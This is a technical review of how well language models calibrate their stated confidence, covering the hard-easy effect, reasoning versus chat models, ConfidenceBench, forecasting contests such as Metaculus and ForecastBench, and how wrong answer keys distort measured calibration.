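In experiments in the 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people also become more overconfident on hard tasks, and that they become underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues think its simplest explanation is regression to the mean: difficulty affects accuracy directly but confidence only loosely, so confidence stays closer to its average.

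In a simple version, a model's confidence $c$ equals its true chance $q$ at some level $m$, and away from that level it moves only a fraction $b$ as far:

$$c = m + b(q - m), \qquad c - q = (1-b)(m-q)$$

If $b$ is less than 1, the gap is positive on questions harder than $m$ and negative on easier ones. Take $m$ = 80% and $b$ = 0.5. On easy questions, which the model gets right 90% of the time, it states 85%. On hard ones, which it gets right 40% of the time, it states 60%. Four studies of this same model could report four different results:

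| Easy and hard questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 85% | 82.5% | −2.5 |
| 80 and 20 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 50 and 50 | 65% | 72.5% | +7.5 |
| 20 and 80 | 50% | 65% | +15 |

The second study would find no gap, although the model is miscalibrated on every question in it.

The averages in Michael and colleagues' study also depend on the mix of question sets. BoolQ and HaluEval supply over two thirds of the questions, and the models were overconfident on both. If all six sets counted equally, the gap would be 7 points instead of 9. With only SciQ and SAT-EN, the study would have found the same models underconfident.

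The level at which confidence matches accuracy also varies between datasets. A straight line through the LifeEval averages for one and twenty years has $b$ = 0.56 and $m$ = 66%. If that line held for other datasets, the models would be underconfident whenever they were right more than 66% of the time, but on BoolQ they were right 82% of the time and still overconfident. Difficulty explains much of the variation in the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the type of question also matters.

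Researchers can create a hard-easy effect by accident if they judge difficulty from the same answers they use to measure confidence. In the extreme case, they count every question the model got wrong as hard, and any confidence above zero on those questions looks like overconfidence. LifeEval avoids this because the life tables set the difficulty before the model answers.

The same arithmetic applies when models differ in ability and the questions stay the same. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overestimated themselves, while stronger ones such as GPT-4o were better calibrated or underconfident. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the well-known finding that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. Confidence that only loosely follows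 ability would produce this pattern even if weaker models had no special difficulty judging their own ability.

Models may also judge difficulty poorly. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. They recognised the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the other tasks barely tracked how often they succeeded.

### How people compare

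People and models can both show a hard-easy effect and still differ in how overconfident they are. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people and five models the same kind of yes-or-no questions, generated by an algorithm so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. People answered 66% correctly and stated 70% confidence on average, so they were overconfident by 4 points. The models were overconfident by 20 points (o1) to 60 points (GPT-3.5), although GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people.

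The two groups were about equally overconfident when they were certain. People who stated 100% were right 81% of the time, much like the better models. They differed at lower levels of confidence:

- For people, a 10-point drop in confidence went with a drop in accuracy of about 5 points. Those who stated 50% were right 54% of the time, so they were slightly underconfident.
- For GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point drop in confidence went with a drop in accuracy of about 25 points. At that rate, a model that is right 82% of the time when it states 100% would be right only 57% of the time when it states 90%.

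These slopes suggest that the causes differ between humans and models. Random noise in confidence makes accuracy change less than confidence, because some of the highest and lowest confidence ratings are extreme only by chance. The human results fit this pattern. In GPT-4o and o1, accuracy changed more than confidence, which noise alone cannot produce. Both models seem to give a narrow range of high confidence ratings to answers with very different chances of being right. Sun and colleagues instead interpret the result as a strong Dunning-Kruger effect, arguing that a model cannot detect what is missing from its training data.

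Sun and colleagues also let people revise their answers after seeing a model's answers. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points, but confidence rose more, so overconfidence roughly doubled. When people also saw the model's confidence, overconfidence nearly tripled, with no significant further gain in accuracy.

Other comparisons are less one-sided. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024) compared people with ChatGPT and Google's Bard on predictions of American football games. ChatGPT was well calibrated, Bard was marginally overconfident and people were slightly underconfident. For all three, confidence was a poor guide to which predictions would be right.

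On other tasks from the same project, both people and models were overconfident before they started, but only people corrected themselves afterwards. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, someone who expected to get 18 questions right and got 15 would typically estimate about 16 after finishing.

Debates can test calibration without an answer key. Only one side can win, so well-calibrated debaters would average 50% confidence of winning. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) found an average of about 73% for models, and cites an earlier study in which college debaters averaged about 65%. The students' estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 points, while the models' were more uniformly high.

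### Reasoning models and chat models on LifeEval

Michael and colleagues classed five of their models as reasoning models and six as chat models. The reasoning models had a mean ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and true chance averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

The slope in the next table is how many points the confidence gap grows for each one-point rise in difficulty. It would be 0 for a model whose confidence followed difficulty perfectly, and about 1 for a model that gave every question the same confidence. The last column is the share of replies that another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged to have clearly used specific values from the life tables.

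| Model | Class | True chance | Confidence | ECE | Slope | Used table values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 71.0% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.19 | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 | 0.3% |
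| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.19 | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.78 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.94 | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 | 7.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 | 0.0% |

Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty, while DeepSeek-R1's followed it closely. But DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had probably memorized parts of the life tables, which would make it much easier to state the right probability. When Michael and colleagues removed every reply with even weak signs of such knowledge, only 35 to 45 questions remained for each of these three models.

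The two larger Claude models provide cleaner evidence. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.037 on its 692 remaining questions, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o and 0.130 for DeepSeek-V3 on about as many. The advantage of reasoning models therefore remains after the check, but the evidence for it comes mainly from two models from one developer.

The division into chat and reasoning models is also doubtful. The paper classes Gemini 2.5 Flash as a chat model, although it can reason at length before answering and solved as many logic puzzles as o3. On LifeEval, its slope resembled those of the reasoning models. The two Claude Sonnet models are classed as reasoning models but solved fewer than half of the logic puzzles, so they may have answered without their extended reasoning mode. If so, that mode does not explain their good results on LifeEval.

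### Comparing models with the same starting point

A fairer test of reasoning training compares reasoning and chat models built from the same base model. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with their chat counterparts on six sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure.

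Higher accuracy cannot explain all of this. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than the chat model GLM-4, yet its ECE was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC higher (0.721 against 0.643).

The paper also compares Qwen3 with and without long reasoning. This would be the best comparison because it uses the same model, but the printed results for Qwen3's thinking mode are identical to those of another model, QwQ, in every column. One row is probably a copy of the other, so this comparison is unreliable.

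To find out when calibration improves, the researchers cut each chain of thought at ten points and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. The reasoning models' confidence became steadily more accurate as the reasoning went on, while the chat models' did not. They then had GPT-4.1 edit the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked that model for its confidence again:

| Reasoning the model could see (TriviaQA) | ECE | AUROC |
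|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without its assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives harmed calibration most, leaving the model no better calibrated than with no reasoning. The edited text contained only the steps that supported the final answer, so the resulting overconfidence is unsurprising. Still, the experiment shows that this model's confidence depends on what its reasoning contains. Yang, Han and colleagues found much less dependence in a small vision-language model, so this dependence may vary with the model or its training.

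Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, separated two stages of reasoning training. In distillation, a model learns to imitate the long chains of thought of a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it tries problems itself and receives a reward for success. The table follows one family of 32-billion-parameter models from the chat version through distillation to reinforcement learning:

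| Chat → distilled → reinforcement | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 9.7% → 65.7% → 51.3% | 0.752 → 0.240 → 0.183 | 0.695 → 0.813 → 0.928 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.4% → 62.6% → 63.6% | 0.411 → 0.217 → 0.174 | 0.603 → 0.798 → 0.790 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5.3% → 7.3% → 6.8% | 0.623 → 0.702 → 0.624 | 0.615 → 0.611 → 0.615 |

Adding accuracy and ECE, again as a rough estimate of mean confidence, gives 85% on AIME for the chat model, 90% after distillation and 70% after reinforcement learning. So distillation improved calibration on AIME by making the answers more accurate, while reinforcement learning seems to have lowered confidence. The rise in AUROC on maths and science is a more convincing improvement, because higher accuracy alone does not produce it.

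None of this carried over to factual recall. At this size, the distilled model had a worse ECE on SimpleQA than the chat model, and the model with reinforcement learning only matched the chat model. Across SimpleQA and a second factual test, the chat model declined 2,492 questions, while the distilled model declined 76 and the model with reinforcement learning declined 63. When the distilled model attempted questions that the chat model had declined, it got only 3.7% right, so declining them was the better choice. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 did better, with an ECE of 0.324 on SimpleQA against 0.515 for DeepSeek-V3, though it also declined less often.

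Reinforcement learning does not always improve calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B with rewards for correct answers only improved accuracy but also raised average confidence, and the paper's measure of overconfidence on AIME problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained this way as systematically overconfident. Unlike the model in Zeng and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-8B started without long reasoning, which may be why the results differ.

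### Does longer reasoning help?

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied how long trained reasoning models reasoned, running o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, ECE got worse and accuracy barely improved, since reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

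Their abstract concludes that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", a stronger claim than their results support. On average across the question sets, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. The evidence for harm comes partly from questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, where ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Because accuracy on these questions is zero, ECE equals the mean confidence. If more effort makes a model right more often, its confidence should rise overall, and some of that increase will be on questions it still gets wrong.

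Mei and colleagues also found a hard-easy pattern in the four reasoning models they tested. Models had higher expected calibration error (ECE) on question sets where their accuracy was lower. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and −0.69 for Claude. When they gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to look for flaws, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but got worse for Claude.

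Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report clearer harm from longer reasoning, but they tested how well models judge scientists' confidence, not how confident models are in their own answers. They took statements from reports by the UN's climate panel, hid the confidence label that the scientists had attached, and had models guess it. As Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, it went from overestimating the scientists' confidence by 6% to overestimating it by 21.3%.

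*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) provides the weakest evidence for harm. It proposes that a model settles on an answer early and then writes reasoning to support it, which raises its confidence but not its accuracy. Hiremath and Hiremath tested this on 47 trick questions, using one 8-billion-parameter model at several reasoning budgets. The model's ECE fell from 0.104 at the light budget to 0.050 at the medium one and 0.015 at the longest, the opposite of what the theory predicts. They also report that confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every budget. That is impossible with these ECEs, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE.

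The length of a model's reasoning may by itself have little effect on confidence or calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* found that forcing models to continue, by adding the word "Wait" at the end of their reasoning, did not reliably improve calibration. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent association between changes in reasoning length and changes in confidence. When the length isn't forced, long reasoning is often a sign that a question is difficult. On the science questions used by Zeng and colleagues, longer chains of thought were associated with lower accuracy and lower confidence, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1.

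## ConfidenceBench and forecasting contests: models scored on their probabilities

ConfidenceBench, a question set from July 2026, and contests in forecasting real events score models on the probabilities they state, which ordinary exams don't do. Their results are some of the best evidence that recent models can be well calibrated or even underconfident. But a high rank doesn't by itself mean that a model judges its own answers well, because knowledge also raises the scores, as does averaging many forecasts in the contests.

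### The ConfidenceBench questions

The first author of the ConfidenceBench paper wrote all 200 multiple-choice questions by hand, and the team keeps them private so that they stay out of training data. There are 50 of each kind:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | A marble goes into a mug with a hole in the bottom, and someone turns the mug upside down on a table. Where is the marble? |
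| High-precision maths | Multiply the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and round to the nearest integer. |
| Word lookup | Give the fifth word of chapter seven of the second Harry Potter book. |
| Unknowable | What colour was the kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026? |

In the maths example, a small slip produces a plausible wrong answer. The square root of 867 is 29.4448…, so the digit is 4 and the answer is 85.

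For each question, the model picks one of four options and states a probability from 0 to 100 that it is right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google three times each. One volunteer also answered everything, with internet access and one minute per question. The main measure is the Brier score. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% can expect

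$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$$

which the paper uses as its baseline. At the other end, someone who knew every answer except the unknowable ones, and guessed those at 25%, would score about 0.047.

The last column below, which is not in the paper, shows the score each participant would have got by stating its own overall accuracy in every answer. This is the base-rate part of the Brier score.

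| Participant | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier if confidence were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
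| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro share first place. Gemini answered more questions correctly, but Opus's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right. The human tester did best on this second measure, with a score 0.103 below the constant forecast, compared with 0.079 for Opus and 0.040 for Gemini. The tester's overall score was 0.002 worse than that of the two models, but this difference is not meaningful, because one person took the test once and Gemini's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.012.

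### Worse than guessing?

Five of the 15 models, those in the last five rows, scored worse than the 0.1875 for random guessing. That baseline assumes an accuracy of 25%, and the Brier score penalizes participants most when their accuracy is near 50%, so a model can be much more accurate than the guesser and equally well calibrated but still score worse. For example, a model that is right two thirds of the time and states 67% confidence in every answer scores 0.22. Claude Opus 4.1 is nearly in this position, though its confidence was informative, since it beat the constant forecast for its accuracy. Of the five, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than its own constant forecast. Its stated probabilities were nearly all either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its high-confidence answers to spatial and word-lookup questions were often wrong.

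Comparing models with similar accuracy avoids the problem. Opus 4.6 was only 1.5 points more accurate than Opus 4.5, yet its ECE was half as large and its Brier score almost a third lower, so most of the gain came from better confidence estimates. GPT-5's Brier score fell from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, and high effort brought no further gain. Its accuracy and ECE hardly changed, so most of the improvement probably came from better discrimination. This is weak evidence that reasoning helps, because each setting had only three runs and the standard deviation at low effort was 0.016.

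Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, but only mildly, since the average gap between its confidence and accuracy cannot exceed its ECE of about 7 points. The category of unknowable questions also exaggerates the underconfidence. The better models usually stated 25% on these questions but were right far more often, which should be impossible if the answers are really unknowable. The human tester got 28% right, about what guessing would give.

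The answer options probably contain hints about which one is correct. Some colours are more likely than others for a kiosk in Madrid, and a person who invents three wrong options may leave hints unintentionally. A model that uses these hints but still treats its answer as a guess will state 25%, especially since the prompt gives 25 as the number for a random guess. The effect on the overall score is small. If a model is right on 40% of these questions and states 25%, its calibration penalty on them is 0.0225, which adds about 0.006 to the total.

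Refusals further complicate the comparison. When a model gives no usable answer, the researchers enter a random option at 25% confidence. They reason that dropping such questions would favor models that refuse the hardest ones. Most refusals were on word lookup, and most of those were about copyright and expressed no uncertainty. They still get the expected score of a perfectly calibrated guesser, 0.1875. A model that answers the same question at 80% confidence, with a one-in-four chance of being right, can expect a worse score of 0.49.

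ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models of the same generation are consistently better calibrated, which holds in the Claude and Gemini families but not for GPT-5 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model. Nano's Brier score of 0.133 was better than that of the full GPT-5 at low effort, perhaps because Nano refused 18.7% of the time and GPT-5 only about 3%.

The paper predates Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The improvement from Opus 4.1 to 4.6 suggests that these newer models may do better, but they may not, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models.

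### How contests score a forecast

A private question set has to stay secret and can contain clues to the answers. Questions about future events avoid both problems as long as the event happens after the model's training data ends. They also require intermediate probabilities, because a well-informed forecaster may have good reason to say 60%, whereas a strong enough model can work out the answer to a maths problem.

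Many forecasting studies use the Brier score. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs contests for people and for AI systems (bots), uses logarithms. To compare two teams on one question, it takes the probability each gave to the outcome that actually happened:

$$h = 100 \ln \frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}$$

Suppose the bots give an event a 60% probability and the professionals give it 75%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 ln(0.60/0.75) = −22. If it doesn't, they score 100 ln(0.40/0.25) = +47, because they gave that outcome 40% and the professionals gave it 25%.

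The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule. If the true chance of the event is $q$, a forecaster who states $p$ has an expected score of $q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$, up to a constant. The slope of this score in $p$ is $q/p - (1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p = q$.

The rule penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising a forecast from 90% to 99% gains about 10 points if the event happens and loses 230 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 90%, the change loses an average of 14 points per question. An overconfident bot can therefore lose the gains from many good forecasts on a single confident error.

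### Ten bots against ten professionals

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and negative scores mean the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the history:

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
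| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, as a geometric average, and an average of −0.26 means 0.3% lower. Neither the summer difference (p = 0.935) nor the change since spring is close to statistically significant.

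The difference between the teams in spring was not significant, but this does not prove that they were equally good. For the 99 questions they had in common, Metaculus gives a 95% interval from −4.87 to +2.37 for the bots' score. The professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bot team did best on numerical questions, where it scored +3.47. There were only 21 of these, but the result is notable because the models Epstein and colleagues tested in 2025 gave ranges that were much too narrow.

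Individually, people were still ahead of the models. Wilson found that professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten in the summer, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

### A team of bots is not one model's confidence

The bots' near-tie comes from a team, and teams have a mathematical advantage. Let $\bar p$ be the mean of $M$ forecasts $p_i$ of an event with outcome $y$. Then

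$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i - \bar p)^2$$

The left side is the squared error of the mean forecast. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the members, and the second measures how much they disagree. So the mean forecast's squared error is never larger than the members' average, and the gap grows as they disagree more. If three bots give an event 60%, 80% and 97% and it doesn't happen, their squared errors average 0.647, while their mean forecast of 79% has a squared error of 0.624.

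Averaging also changes calibration. It pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle, which helps if the members are overconfident. If they are already calibrated and hold different information, the average comes out underconfident. Good calibration in a team is therefore compatible with poor calibration in every member. (For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus uses the median instead of the mean. The identity doesn't apply exactly, but a median also discards extreme forecasts.)

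In the spring contest, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, compared with −1.25 for the team of ten. Adding many weaker bots lowered the score, and in the summer contest a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

A single bot often combines several model runs. According to its developer, the spring winner, GreeneiBot2, searches for news with several tools in parallel, then makes several forecasts and combines them. Metaculus also ran 65 simpler bots to compare models, all with nearly the same prompt. It included background information, a summary of recent news, and instructions to give extra weight to the status quo and end with a probability. Their probabilities are much closer to the stated confidence in earlier studies. The best of these bots, which used GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort, was the only one of the 65 to reach the top 20 in the main bot contest. OpenAI's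 much older o3 came fourth among them, behind GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, though their intervals overlapped widely.

Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026.

### When the market price is in the prompt

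ForecastBench is a continuously updated test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind also reached this level. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. The institute cautions that its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation.

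Critics of this result also point out that entrants can see market prices for some ForecastBench questions. These questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. A model that copies the price will look well calibrated if the market is, without having judged anything itself. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. Good Judgment has a financial interest here because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but a correlation that high leaves little room for independent judgment.

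In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared forecasters on ForecastBench with the price they saw. Of the 527 forecasters listed by 11 August 2026, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had demonstrably done better after a correction for the number of comparisons. (Without the correction, about 26 of the 527 would seem to beat the price by luck at the usual 5% threshold.) Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so the human benchmark has not demonstrably beaten the price either.

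### Overconfidence on Kalshi questions, and a mix-up of scales

A reliability diagram shows whether forecasts are too extreme or too cautious, which ranks and average scores do not. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) made one for five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. All the questions resolved after the models' training data ended, and the models had no search tool.

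Nel's paper reports severe overconfidence. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.395, and in the 104 cases where its stated confidence was above 90%, it was apparently right only 33.7% of the time. Nel concludes that long reasoning makes calibration worse and that four of the five models forecast worse than always stating the base rate would. Other researchers have repeated the second claim.

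The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability that the answer is "yes", so a model that gives an event a 10% chance should answer "no" and state 10%. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one probability below 50%. It was almost certainly stating its confidence in its own answer, but the analysis read "no, 90%" as a 90% chance of "yes". The 33.7% is the share of those questions that resolved "yes", not the share GPT-5.2 got right.

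Another table in the paper avoids most of the problem, because it treats a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no":

| Model | Answered "no" | Stated below 50% | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 69.3% | 73.8% | +4.5 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 64.3% | 73.7% | +9.4 | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 67.1% | 79.4% | +12.3 | 0.298 |
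| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 65.3% | 80.1% | +14.8 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3 235B | 228 | 117 | 65.7% | 81.7% | +16.0 | 0.297 |

Without the mix-up, all five models were still overconfident on average, and GPT-5.2 was wrong 27.7% of the time when it stated more than 90% confidence. But its gap between confidence and accuracy is similar to those of Kimi-K2 and Qwen3, and the results no longer support the claims about base rates and the harm of reasoning.

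Claude Opus 4.5 mostly used the scale as asked, so its published curve is usable. Its forecasts were too extreme at both ends. Events it gave about a 5% chance happened 19% of the time, and events it gave about a 95% chance happened 70% of the time, though the second figure comes from only 20 forecasts. Opus was overconfident by 4.5 points on average, which could be chance because accuracy on 300 questions has a margin of error of about 5 points.

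### Calibrated, but not very informative

A larger test found smaller errors. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave four Claude models and two Qwen models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. The models saw only the question, without news or prices. For about 1,500 events from mid-2025 onwards, the paper splits the Brier score of an Opus model into its parts:

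| Part of the Brier score | Value |
|---|---|
| Calibration (lower is better) | 0.012 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.034 |
| Base rate | 0.215 |
| Total | 0.193 |

The square root of 0.012 is 0.11, so the stated probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 11 percentage points. Perfect foresight would have scored 0.215 for discrimination, and the model scored about a sixth of that. Its main problem was distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, which is understandable without access to news. Given that limitation, it was right to state moderate probabilities.

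All four Claude models beat the constant base-rate forecast by 0.024 to 0.033. Newer versions were no better, and Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1. The smaller Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, did worse than that forecast.

Li and colleagues count about 480 events in Sonnet 4.6's scored set that took place before its training data ended, although they describe these events as later than the training data of every Claude model. For Opus 4.6, only 51 of 1,501 events took place before its training data ended, so this overlap hardly affects the Opus results.

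In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win a day before each football match. The calibration curves for the models' average forecast roughly follow the diagonal, with deviations in several ranges but no consistent bias toward overconfidence or underconfidence. However, averaging can hide overconfidence in individual models.

The same models also rated their general confidence in each forecast. The outcome they considered most likely occurred in 49.8% of matches in the lowest group of ratings and 73.1% in the highest, and the Brier score fell from 0.620 to 0.423 between those groups. (Assigning equal probabilities to the three possible outcomes would score 0.667.) The ratings were useful for ranking the forecasts, even though they were not calibrated probabilities.

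If a model's errors are regular, a program can correct them afterwards. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, trained a small additional model on past outcomes and on the forecasts of human crowds. It turns a single stated probability into a beta distribution, a curve over all possible values of the event's true chance, with two parameters:

$$p \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

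The mean becomes the corrected forecast, and a narrower curve means a firmer forecast. Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) both have a mean of 80%, but their standard deviations are 12 and 4 percentage points. The corrected forecasts were generally more accurate and better calibrated than those of models trained specifically for forecasting. The width of the curve also predicted errors better than the models' own stated confidence did.

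Corrections of this kind assume that new questions resemble old ones, and forecasts about AI itself may be an exception. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. One such miss is weak evidence of miscalibration, since one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest that forecasters are miscalibrated on this topic. A calibration curve that pools politics, sport and technology could easily hide this.

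## Expert exams and document search: how wrong answer keys change the result

Forecasts are scored against what happened, but exams are scored against an answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. If a tenth of the answers in a key are wrong, even a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident, because the grader rejects some of its right answers.

Let $e$ be the share of wrong keys, $q$ the model's true chance of being right, and $m$ the chance that a wrong answer happens to match a wrong key. The grader then accepts a share of

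$$(1-e)\,q + e\,(1-q)\,m$$

With $e$ = 0.1 and $q$ = 0.95, measured accuracy is between 85.5% and 86%. A model with 95% stated confidence that is right 95% of the time therefore appears about 9 points overconfident. The distortion is largest on questions the model is most likely to get right. If $m$ is near zero, measured accuracy drops by $e \times q$, which is 9.5 points when the model is right 95% of the time but 3 points when it is right 30% of the time. A grader that rejects right answers because of their wording has the same effect.

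### SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts on which long reasoning helped little. The test has 4,326 questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. In the ordinary version, which doesn't ask for confidence, o1-preview answered 42.7% correctly, GPT-4o 38.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%.

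To measure calibration, researchers asked four OpenAI models for a best guess and a confidence score between 0% and 100%, then plotted accuracy against confidence in 15 bins. Accuracy rose with confidence but stayed well below it for all four models. GPT-4o and o1-preview were better calibrated than their smaller "mini" versions.

The researchers also asked each question 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. For o1-preview, frequency and accuracy roughly matched, so the model was close to calibrated by this measure despite being overconfident by the other. The comparison slightly favours sample agreement, because the researchers counted differently worded answers as different, which lowers the measured agreement.

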